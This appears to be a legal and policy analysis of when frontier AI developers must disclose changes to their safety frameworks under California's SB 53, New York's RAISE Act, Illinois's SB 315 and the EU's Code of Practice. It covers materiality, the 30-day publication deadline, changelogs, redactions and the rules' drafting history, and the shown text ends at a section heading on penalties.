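# When developers must disclose changes to their frontier AI safety frameworks: the timing rules in California, New York, Illinois and the EU

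## What safety frameworks are and how a law can time the disclosure of changes

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of highly capable AI models explains how it tests those models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. The dangers include expert help with building biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out on its own, and models that escape their developers' control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the first version of its framework in September 2023, and other large developers followed. These frameworks were voluntary at first, but laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now cover them. The state laws call the document a "frontier AI framework" and the EU's code of practice calls it a "Safety and Security Framework", but the two are much alike.

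Developers often revise their frameworks, and each of the four jurisdictions has a rule on when they must disclose a revision. None of these rules requires a developer to tell the public about a change before it takes effect. Under the state laws, developers have 30 days to publish a material change. Under the EU Code, they have five business days to give an update to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office.

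### What a framework contains and why it changes

The core of most frameworks is a promise that if a model turns out to be able to do a certain dangerous thing, the developer will put certain safeguards in place before releasing it. The level of ability that triggers the promise is called a capability threshold. The safeguards are called mitigations, and they include filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

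California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a framework to cover ten subjects. These include thresholds, mitigations, the review before a decision to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, the use of outside assessors, the response to safety incidents, the risks of internal use, and the developer's procedure for updating the framework. New York and Illinois adopted the list almost word for word.

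The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets some requirements that the state laws do not. A developer must define and justify tiers of risk, and estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has already reached. It must describe whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to go ahead with a model. It must also explain how it determines that a new version of the framework is final, which the Code calls confirmation.

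For example, a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. The policy allowed Anthropic to deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds that ASL-2 safeguards were enough. Anthropic could also deploy a model that had crossed a threshold if it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and confirmed through a follow-up assessment that the model needed nothing further. If Anthropic could not immediately put in place the ASL-3 safeguards a model needed, it committed to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

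If Anthropic had raised the threshold in this passage, the same model, with the same test results, could have been released under the weaker safeguards. That would have been a loosening change, one that lets a developer do more or do it with fewer safeguards. Lowering the threshold would have been a tightening change.

The developer picks the thresholds, arranges the tests and judges the results. California's legislators deliberately left these decisions to developers. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, SB 53 trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise, and it gives public bodies the means to check the companies' claims.

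All three state laws require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that violates its framework. A developer that revises its framework therefore changes the standard to which the state can hold it. The timing of disclosure matters because, if a developer could change its framework without telling anyone, an outsider who saw it release a risky model could not tell whether it had broken a commitment in the framework or had withdrawn that commitment the week before.

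Developers can have good reasons to revise their frameworks. The EU Code lists examples of events that should prompt a reassessment: a material change in how the developer builds models, a serious incident or near miss, safeguards that have become less effective, or a model that has developed new capabilities. Even without such an event, the Code requires an assessment every 12 months once a model is on the market, and the state laws require a review at least once a year. Anthropic has long said that it wants its policy to be iterative. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, less than three years after the first version. The layout is quite different from that of the passage above. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports, and covers the ASLs only in notes in an appendix.

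A developer may also revise its framework because a promise has become burdensome, or because a competitor has released a similar model without making the same promise. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives from the respectable ones, and a single revision can have both kinds.

### The four instruments

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. It finds the same four duties in all of them: to have a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and mitigate them. The nine differ more in whom they cover.

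The three state laws share their main definitions. A frontier model is one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that develops such models and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers need a framework. Smaller ones must still publish a transparency report, a public document about the model and its intended uses, before or when they deploy a new frontier model. The frameworks address "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

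California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 1, 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The state's attorney general enforces it, and the law firm Davis Polk (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. As of early December 2026, it is the only one of the three state laws in force.

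New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is also a statute and applies from January 1, 2027. It covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated, even in part, in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the final version on March 27, 2026. The amendments brought the law close to California's. They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million. The attorney general can sue for these penalties. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and, unlike any agency under California's law, may write rules that add reporting or publication requirements, including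 a requirement to send frameworks to the office.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), into law on July 6, 2026. Capitol News Illinois reported his complaint that Congress and the president should have passed something similar but had been unwilling to. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but developers don't have to have a framework until January 1, 2028. During 2027, they will owe Illinois only a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and that the penalties are the same as in New York. They identify its main novelty as an annual audit of each large developer by an independent third party.

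Unlike the state laws, the EU Code is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it, and it was published on July 10, 2025. It is backed by a binding law, the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. CSIS notes that the EU's computing thresholds are lower than the American ones and that the EU can also designate smaller models, so the regime covers more models than any state law. It also covers more risks, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a developer that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter can use it to show that it meets these duties, although adherence is not conclusive evidence. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google,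 Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the Commission will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code, while other developers must show compliance by other means and may face more requests for information. A signatory may withdraw at any time, but the AI Act still applies to it. The Commission has had the power to enforce the Act, through its AI Office, since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's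 first requests for information*. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Before, during, after, or in private

A developer's framework might require an outside laboratory to test every new model for weapons-related capabilities. If the developer decides to drop that requirement from March 1, 2027, what everyone else learns, and when, depends on the kind of timing rule that applies.

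Under a rule of advance notice, the developer must disclose a change some time before it takes effect. If the notice period were 30 days, the new text of a framework due to change on March 1 would have to be public by the end of January, while the old text still governed. Researchers, customers, employees and legislators could then object while the developer could still change its mind. Unless the law also gave someone the power to block the change, the developer could read every objection and still go ahead on March 1. Public agencies in the United States commonly make rules in this way. New York's RAISE Act does not require developers to give advance notice of changes to their frameworks, but Davis Polk notes that the state's Department of Financial Services must go through notice and comment before it adopts regulations under the Act.

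A law can instead require developers to publish a change when it takes effect. The developer publishes the new text on March 1, the day it starts to apply. Outsiders can't object beforehand, but the framework they find on the developer's website is the one the developer is following. The state laws already have a similar rule for new models, which requires a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment.

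With publication afterward, which is how the state laws treat frameworks, the change takes effect on March 1 and the developer has until a deadline to disclose it. For up to 30 days, the public may be reading a version that no longer applies, and the developer may release a model without the outside test. Outsiders eventually get the changed framework and the developer's justification for the change. They can compare these with the old version and with what the developer did next, and legislators can use them when they next consider amending the law. This suits the purpose Ziosi ascribes to SB 53, which is to generate evidence for later policy, but it is less useful to someone who wanted to stop this particular change.

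A law could require private notice to a regulator before a change, on the day, or later. The EU Code requires it within five business days of confirmation, which is after the fact. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework, whereas a framework published under the state laws may leave out trade secrets and security details. Signatories commit to publishing only summarised versions of their frameworks, and only "as necessary", so an outsider may have to rely on the AI Office to notice that the laboratory test is gone and ask why.

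A legislature could combine these rules. It could require private notice before a change and publication on the day it takes effect, or it could treat changes that weaken a framework differently from those that strengthen it. This distinction matters most for advance notice, because a waiting period that delays the removal of a safeguard also delays the addition of one, unless the law exempts changes that strengthen the framework.

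## Deciding whether a change has to be disclosed

California, New York and Illinois require a developer to disclose a change to its framework only if the change is a "material modification", and their laws leave the developer to judge what is material. The EU Code's disclosure rules cover every update, however small.

### "Material modification" in the state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not define "material modification", though it defines twelve other terms, including "property" and "model weight". The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines sixteen terms, but not that one. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed version of SB 315, an official text that predates the final Act, does not define it either.

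The developer therefore makes the initial decision about whether a change is material. It doesn't need a ruling from anyone, and it doesn't have to tell the state about changes it judges immaterial. If the attorney general learns of such a change and disagrees, the remedy is a lawsuit, and a court would have to decide what "material" means. A developer that judged wrongly could not rely on the good-faith exception in each law, because it covers false or misleading statements and not a failure to publish. Good faith might still reduce the penalty, which in California and New York depends on how severe the violation was.

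By definition, a framework consists of protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a natural reading is that a modification is material if it could affect how the developer assesses or limits those risks. Correcting a spelling mistake would not qualify, but adding a safeguard would, because the laws cover modifications that tighten a framework as well as those that loosen it.

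A developer could also write its own test for whether a change to its framework has to be disclosed. The framework must already describe how the developer revisits and updates it, including "any criteria that trigger updates", and how the developer determines that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. The laws don't require a similar explanation for changes to the framework itself, but a developer that included one would have to follow it, because it must comply with its own framework.

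Law firms have done little to explain what "material" means. Mayer Brown (2025), Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) and Goodwin only restate California's clause, and Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, which draws on lawyers at five firms, only restates New York's. One of those lawyers, Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine, pointed out that the word "material" in the definition of catastrophic risk lets companies set aside risks that they can plausibly call immaterial. Companies presumably have similar room when they classify their own revisions. Another, Vivek Mohan of Gibson Dunn, advised developers to keep an "objectively reasonable narrative" for regulators and the public. Following that advice would mean keeping at least a dated note of the reasons for not publishing a change.

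None of the three states seems to have issued guidance on what "material" means as of early December 2026. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* sets up a yearly review of definitions, but only for "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". New York is more likely to define materiality. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the rulemaking authority of the state's Department of Financial Services as broad, and it is probably broad enough to cover such a definition. So far the department's new AI office has opened registration for large developers, and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A New York definition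 could matter beyond the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as a de facto national standard, and a developer with a single framework would have little reason to apply a different test in each state.

The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law. That choice also affects materiality, because the vaguer a framework is, the more a developer can change its practices without changing the text.

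In California, nobody routinely checks the developer's judgment about whether a change is material. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The objection applies especially to decisions about materiality, because a developer that wrongly judges a change immaterial may publish nothing that could arouse suspicion.

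It is also unclear whether a developer may leave an immaterial change unpublished. Separately from its rule on modifications, each law requires the developer to publish the framework that applies to its models. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online explainer, describes the California duty as keeping the published framework "up to date", which would cover small edits. But a legislature that wanted every edit published had little reason to single out material changes, except to set a deadline and require a justification for them. A cautious developer can avoid the problem by publishing every version.

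### Every update under the EU Code

Measure 1.3 of the European Commission's Code requires a changelog "for any update of the Framework", so even a corrected spelling mistake needs an entry. The changelog must describe how and why the developer updated the text, and give a version number and the date of the change. Once the developer has confirmed the updated framework, it sends it to the AI Office.

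The EU changelog also has to describe the changes themselves. The state laws require a developer to publish the modified framework and its reasons for the modification, but not to list what it changed or give the date, so a reader may have to compare the old and new texts line by line. However, the Code requires the developer to give its changelog only to the AI Office, not to publish it.

The Code also has a gap, because a framework need only contain a "high-level description" of most processes and measures. Some items require more detail, including the risk tiers, the justification for them, and the points at which the developer will run extra tests. A developer can change practices below the required level of detail without updating its framework.

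### Six kinds of change

A framework might promise that if a model at least doubles the rate at which novices succeed at a set of laboratory tasks relevant to biological weapons, the developer will add a filter that blocks dangerous requests and have an outside laboratory test the filter before release. The developer could change this promise in at least six ways.

| Kind of change | Example | State laws | EU Code |
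|---|---|---|---|
| Raised capability threshold | The model must triple the success rate before the developer has to add the filter | Material | Update, with changelog |
| Dropped safeguard | The outside laboratory no longer tests the filter | Material | Update, with changelog |
| Redefined term | "Novice" now means someone with a biology degree | Material if it affects which models need the filter | Update, with changelog |
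| Promise moved to a separate document | The list of tasks moves to an internal testing manual | Arguable, both for the move and for later edits to the manual | The move is an update; later edits may not be |
| New exception | Models for selected customers need no outside test | Material | Update, with changelog |
| New reading of unchanged words | A laboratory owned by the developer's main investor now counts as "outside" | Probably not a modification | Probably not an update |

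Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 is an easy case, but a developer might argue that raising it from 2 to 2.1 is immaterial. Whether that is true depends on how its models score. If the model it is about to release multiplies the success rate by 2.05, the small rise removes that model's filter. An outsider who doesn't know the score can't tell whether the change matters.

A change can be material even if it is harmless, as when a developer replaces a safeguard with one that is equally good. Replacing an outside test with an internal one, for example, alters how the developer limits a catastrophic risk, and the use of third parties is one of the ten subjects that the framework must cover. If the developer believes the internal test is just as good, it should say why in the published justification, where others can assess the argument.

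Redefining a glossary term can stop a commitment from ever applying, even if the commitment's wording stays the same. Suppose a threshold is reached when a model at least doubles the share of novices who complete a set of tasks. If "novice" means someone without biology training, and 10 percent of these people succeed unaided, the model reaches the threshold when 20 percent succeed with its help. If the developer redefines "novice" to mean a biology graduate, and 60 percent of graduates succeed unaided, the threshold becomes 120 percent, which no model can reach. The EU Code requires a changelog entry for this edit whatever its effect. Under the state laws, disclosure depends on someone at the developer noticing the effect and accepting that it makes the edit material.

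A new exception is material from the day the developer writes it, even if no model yet qualifies, because the framework now permits a release that it used to forbid. Using an existing exception does not modify the framework. For example, if the framework already allows the chief executive to waive the outside test in an emergency, neither the state rules nor the EU changelog covers a waiver. In the states, the model's transparency report may reveal the waiver, because it must summarise how far outside evaluators took part.

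Moving a promise into another document raises the question of whether that document is part of the framework. A developer that moves the list of tasks to an internal manual can say that it has changed only the location. Six months later, it could replace the hardest tasks in the manual with easier ones, or the reverse, without changing the published framework. The statutory definition offers some protection against this. All three states define a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks, whatever its title, and a testing manual fits that description well. If the manual is part of the framework, a material edit to it starts the 30-day period.

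The developer would answer that the law requires it to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, which suggests a summary rather than every underlying manual. That answer is somewhat weaker in New York, where the New York State Legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each subject. Michael Atleson of DLA Piper told Cybersecurity Law Report that the words "in detail" may not change what a framework looks like, but they would give the attorney general an argument against a developer that had moved the substance of its framework into internal manuals.

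### New readings of unchanged words

The investor-owned laboratory is the hardest case because the developer has not edited its framework, which still requires a test by an outside laboratory. For two years the developer took this to mean a laboratory with no ties to the company, but then its safety committee decided that one owned by its main investor would qualify. Because the text is unchanged, the developer has no modified framework to publish or modification to justify under the state laws, and no update to enter in a changelog or send to the AI Office under the EU Code. A developer can therefore loosen its commitments in a way that matters as much as dropping a safeguard, and may have nothing to disclose under any of the four instruments.

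One argument against this conclusion again relies on the definition of a framework. If the committee writes its new reading into guidance that staff must follow, the guidance is arguably a documented protocol, so adopting it modifies the framework. That argument seems sound for a standing instruction, but it fails if the committee only approves one laboratory for one model without setting a general rule.

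Instead of relying on the disclosure rule, the attorney general could sue the developer for failing to comply with its framework, arguing that an investor's laboratory was never an "outside" one. The vaguer the framework's original wording, the better the developer's chances of defending its reading. If the developer had announced that an outside laboratory tested the filter but did not say who owned it, the ban on materially misleading statements about compliance might apply. The good-faith exception to that ban would help the developer if its statement was also reasonable under the circumstances.

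Illinois's requirement for regular audits begins on January 1, 2028. Under the engrossed bill, the auditor must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements and include the developer's explanation and rationale. Complying with the framework is one of those requirements, so an auditor would have to decide what "outside" means. An auditor who found the new reading reasonable might not mention it.

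In the EU, a signatory must keep the description of its processes up to date, and a new reading of the same words can make that description misleading. The Code's recitals also call for interpreting its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. The AI Office could argue on this basis that the developer should have updated its framework, but it would first have to learn of the new reading. Signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation, and a decision to accept an investor's laboratory probably counts as one, but they hand over these records only on request.

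### Reviews that end without a change

The state laws require a developer to review its framework every year but to update it only "as appropriate". A developer can therefore complete its review, conclude that the framework is still adequate, and leave it unchanged. Some summaries of the California law omit "as appropriate". Goodwin and Mayer Brown, for example, both describe a duty to review and update the framework every year, which would mean at least one new version annually.

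A developer that reviews its framework and leaves it unchanged has nothing to disclose. The laws don't require it to publish the review, the conclusion, or even the date. An outsider who finds the same framework on the website two years running can't tell whether the developer reviewed it carefully or forgot about it. The Illinois audit should also help here, because the auditor must examine compliance with the whole section that contains the review duty. The developer must then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

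A developer's own criteria can make the duty stricter. If the developer commits in its framework to updating it after any serious incident, failing to do so would violate the framework, even if the yearly review is not yet due.

The EU equivalent, the Framework assessment, is more demanding. A developer must complete one every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds, such as a serious incident, to believe that something has materially undermined, or will materially undermine, the adequacy of its framework or its adherence to it. The developer considers whether its processes suit the risks of its models, given how it develops and uses them now and how it expects to over the next 12 months. It also records every instance since the last assessment in which it did not follow the framework, explains why, and makes a plan to correct the problem if there is a risk of further lapses.

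If the assessment shows that the framework needs changing, the developer must update it without undue delay, and the changelog and notification duties follow. Otherwise, these duties don't arise. Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office access to frameworks and their updates, but doesn't mention assessments. So under that measure, a developer need not give the AI Office an assessment that lists several lapses but leads to no change in the framework's text, though the Office can demand documents under the AI Act.

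The EU Code requires a framework to remain "at least state-of-the-art", so one that met this standard in 2025 can later fall short even if the developer leaves it unchanged. The state laws contain no comparable standard.

### Redacted changes

Even when a change is plainly material, a developer may be able to redact part of it. The state laws allow redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Marian Waldmann Agarwal of Morrison Foerster expects developers to redact frameworks more heavily than transparency reports, according to Cybersecurity Law Report.

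Suppose the developer in the example had always redacted the multiplier in its threshold, arguing that it would help people misuse the model. When the developer raises the multiplier from two to three, the old and new public versions look identical. It must still publish the new version with a justification for the modification, so readers should learn that something changed. But the permission to redact covers any document the developer publishes to comply with the section, presumably including the justification. The public might learn only that the developer revised its biological threshold in light of new evidence, and not whether it loosened or tightened the threshold.

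The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. This is separate from the justification for the modification. The developer must explain why it is withholding the number, but it need not mark which hidden passages have changed since the previous version. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, which would let an attorney general investigating the developer compare the two figures. In Illinois, the auditor will also have access to the unredacted versions, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

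The AI Office receives the full text and the changelog, so redactions don't hide changes from it. The European public, however, may see less than the American public. A signatory may redact its published summary to remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would make its safeguards less effective, and Measure 10.2 doesn't require it to mark or explain the removals. A reader therefore can't tell whether a threshold is missing because the developer removed it or because the document is only a summary. A signatory need not publish a summary at all if all its models are "similarly safe or safer" than suitable reference models.

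## Publishing a changed framework within 30 days under the state laws

The 30-day rule for publishing a material change is a single sentence in each state's law, and it leaves some practical points open, including when the 30-day period starts.

### California's clause, phrase by phrase

Under California's section 22757.12(b)(2), a large frontier developer that "makes a material modification to its frontier AI framework" must "clearly and conspicuously publish" the modified framework and "a justification for that modification within 30 days".

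The 30 days start when a developer "makes" a modification, but the statute doesn't define "makes." Suppose a developer's board approves a change on April 1, 2027, and the new text takes effect on April 12. The 30 days could start on either date. Approval seems the better reading, because the board amends the framework when it votes for the change, even if the amendment applies only later. But the developer could argue that its framework didn't change until April 12.

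The choice matters more when the two dates are far apart. Suppose the board approves a change on April 1 that takes effect on July 1. If the 30 days run from approval, the developer has to publish by early May, about two months before the change takes effect. The public would get this advance notice only because the developer chose a late effective date. If the 30 days run from the effective date, the developer can wait until about a month after the change takes effect. A cautious developer would count from the earlier date. It could also state in its framework which approval makes a change final, as the EU Code requires.

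None of the three AI laws has its own rule for counting days, so each state's general rule applies. California's Code of Civil Procedure excludes the first day and includes the last. If the last day falls on a weekend or holiday, the deadline moves to the next day that is neither. For a change made on April 1, 2027, day one is April 2 and day 30 is May 1. May 1 is a Saturday, so the developer has until Monday, May 3. New York's General Construction Law and Illinois's Statute on Statutes give the same date. All three states count calendar days, while the EU Code counts business days.

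The developer must publish the whole modified framework, apart from any redactions, not just the changed passages. The clause sets no minimum content for the justification. One sentence about "lessons from recent testing" might be enough, and the developer doesn't have to explain how the change affects risk. But the same section bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a developer that dropped an outside test to meet a launch date could not safely write that it did so because the test had stopped finding problems.

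Each modification needs its own justification. A developer that makes one material change on April 1 and another on April 20 has until May 3 to publish the first and until May 20 to publish the second. On a literal reading, publishing a single version on May 3 with both changes isn't enough, because the clause requires publication of the framework as it stood after the first change. The same reading requires a developer that loosens its framework on April 1 and restores the old text on April 20 to publish the loosened version, because the loosening was a material modification and the clause has no exception for changes that a developer later reverses.

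California's clause doesn't specify where to publish the modified framework and the justification. Subdivision (a) requires the framework to be on the developer's website, so the modified framework must go there. The justification could perhaps appear elsewhere, such as in a post on another platform, but it is hardly "conspicuous" if readers of the framework can't easily find it.

The $500 million revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, so a company that already trains frontier models becomes a large frontier developer on the January 1 after its revenue first exceeds that amount. The 30-day clause doesn't cover a change the company made to its framework the month before. But the company must have a framework on its website from January 1, because the section has no grace period for companies that newly qualify.

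### A last date for publication, but no first date for effect

The duty to publish arises only once the developer has changed its framework, and the clause doesn't stop the new text from taking effect before it is published.

The next subdivision, by contrast, requires a developer to publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with," deploying a new frontier model. Courts usually treat such a difference between neighbouring parts of one statute as deliberate.

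The more natural view is that the specific rule on modifications lets a developer leave its old framework up for 30 days. The best argument for an earlier duty is that subdivision (a) requires a developer to publish a framework "that applies to" its models. If that duty is continuous, a developer breaches it as soon as its website shows a superseded version. But a developer would then have to publish every material change immediately, and the 30 days would be useful only for writing the justification. Courts avoid readings that give a provision so little effect. Which version the developer must follow in the meantime is a separate question.

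California does not appear to have amended the clause in 2026. Its main new AI safety law that year, SB 813, works alongside SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the bill creates a commission to write standards for auditors who assess AI systems. The committee lists SB 53's framework duty as existing law, and none of the provisions it describes would change that duty. CIO Dive reported that Newsom signed the bill together with AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors. The commission could eventually write a standard for checking whether a developer published its changes on time, but failing to meet it would not in itself make the developer liable.

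### New York's and Illinois's versions

The New York State Legislature's section 1421(2)(b) has the same sentence as California's, except that it spells out "thirty", so the reading above applies to New York too. A stated aim in the findings that open the amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) is disclosure that gives the government and the public "timely and accurate information". Someone could cite that aim to argue for earlier publication, but a general statement of purpose would not usually override an explicit 30-day deadline.

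A developer that materially changes its framework shortly before New York's rules take effect on January 1, 2027 may have less than 30 days to publish the change. If it makes the change on December 15, 2026, California gives it until January 14 to publish. New York's 30-day clause probably doesn't cover the change, because the developer made it before the clause applied. The developer would then have no 30-day period to rely on in New York if its website still showed the old text on January 1, when the state's general duty to publish a framework starts. It can avoid the problem by publishing the change before that date.

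The Illinois clause requires the developer to publish the justification "on its website", while California and New York don't specify where it must appear.

Under the final text from the Illinois General Assembly, the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (section 99), but it requires a framework only "Beginning January 1, 2028" (section 10(a)). Davis Wright Tremaine and Levi and colleagues both give 2028 for the framework. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) opens with the Act's 2027 effective date, followed by the duty to disclose safety practices, so a reader could easily think the framework requirement also starts in 2027.

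But the 30-day clause, in section 10(b)(2), has no starting date of its own. The Act defines a framework as documented protocols for catastrophic risks, whether or not Illinois requires the developer to have them. California already requires every large developer to have such protocols. So if a developer changes its framework in June 2027, the attorney general could argue that it has modified "its frontier AI framework" and must publish the change within 30 days under Illinois law.

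That argument is probably wrong. Subsection (b) governs how developers maintain the document that subsection (a) requires, and it would be strange for Illinois to make developers publish changes to a framework that they don't yet have to publish. The dispute also matters little in practice, because a developer that puts its changed framework and the justification on its website in time for California will also meet Illinois's requirement.

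### Where the 30 days came from

The rule goes back to SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. It changed several times before becoming part of the current laws.

| Text | Changes covered | What the developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, draft of June 5, 2024 | All | Send an updated copy to a state regulator | 10 business days |
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 (vetoed) | Material | Publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general | 30 days |
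| SB 53, draft of July 8, 2025 | Material | Publish the new version and a justification | 30 days |
| SB 53 as signed, September 2025 | Material | Publish the new version and a justification | 30 days |
| RAISE Act as first signed, December 2025 | Material | Publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's homeland security division | None |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Material | Publish the new version and a justification | 30 days |
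| Illinois SB 315 as signed, July 2026 | Material | Publish the new version and a justification on its website | 30 days |

The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 was closer to the EU Code than to SB 53. It would have required developers to send every modified "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a framework, to a proposed Frontier Model Division, but that clause did not require them to publish it. By August, the bill had dropped the division and the duty had become one to publish.

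The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024), as passed by legislators, required publication "within 30 days of the modification". SB 53 omits "of the modification". This probably doesn't change the meaning, since making the modification is the only event in the sentence that could start the 30 days. SB 1047 also required developers to keep the dates of all updates and revisions for as long as the model was available and for five years afterward, which would have helped an attorney general establish when the 30 days began. SB 53 has no similar rule on dates.

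SB 53 added the requirement to publish a justification for each change, which was in the clause by July 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The same analysis quotes Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047, in which he agreed that "Safety protocols must be adopted" but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. His objection did not concern the deadline for publishing changes, which may be why SB 53 kept the 30 days, even though the committee called it narrower and "light-touch".

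New York's RAISE Act, as Hochul signed it in December 2025, required a developer to publish a redacted safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. The developer then had to review the protocol every year and, if it made material modifications, publish it again "in the same manner", but the Act set no deadline for doing so. A developer could have argued that any reasonable time would do. The attorney general could have answered that "the same manner" meant before the next deployment, since the original protocol had to be published before deployment. On that reading, a developer could have changed its protocol without publishing the change right away, but could not have released a new model until it had published it.

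The amending bill repealed and replaced the whole article and moved the effective date from March 2026, 90 days after signing, to January 1, 2027. It gave developers a definite deadline for publishing framework changes and a new duty to justify them, but removed the possible link to deployment and the requirement to send the state a copy automatically. The original text still causes confusion. In July 2026, Levi and colleagues described New York's law as having a $100 million test for computing costs and a threshold of 100 casualties, but the amended Act has no cost test and its casualty threshold is more than 50.

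None of the seven texts in the table requires a developer to announce a framework change before it takes effect. Even SB 1047, which would have required developers to publish their protocols before they began training a model, would have let them publish a changed version up to 30 days after the change. It therefore seems unlikely that legislators seriously considered requiring advance notice and then dropped it, although someone may have proposed it in another draft or in negotiations.

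### Disclosures that must come first

The three laws do require some disclosures before a developer acts, and the transparency report is the main example. A large developer's report must summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. Illinois also requires these summaries to be machine-readable.

A transparency report can therefore reveal a framework change before the new framework appears. If a developer drops its outside test on April 1 and releases a model on April 10, the report is due on April 10, but the new framework isn't due until May 1. A careful reader of the report might notice that no outsider had tested the model. But the report is due only when the developer deploys a model, which the laws define as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination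 with other software. A developer doesn't owe a report if it uses the model only inside the company or gives it to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it.

New York's rule on disclosure statements is stricter, because under the New York State Senate's text a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of running the scheme. The statement covers the company rather than its safety practices, and lists the developer's names and addresses, three contact people and its main owners. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent or did so in the past five years, while a public company must list only owners of 50 percent or more.

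The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model transfers or the reported information changes materially. The Act gives no extra time for an early renewal. So if a new investor takes a 10 percent stake in a private developer, the developer probably has to update its statement at once to keep operating lawfully. A developer that drops an outside safety test, by contrast, has 30 days to publish the change. In Illinois, developers will have to renew their statements every year.

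The laws set shorter deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents to the government, which Levi and colleagues give as 72 hours in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California. An incident may call for an urgent response, but a framework change rarely does. The difficulty of meeting the deadline doesn't explain why framework changes get more time, because a developer can prepare to publish a change in advance but can't control when an incident happens.

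### Penalties and who may sue

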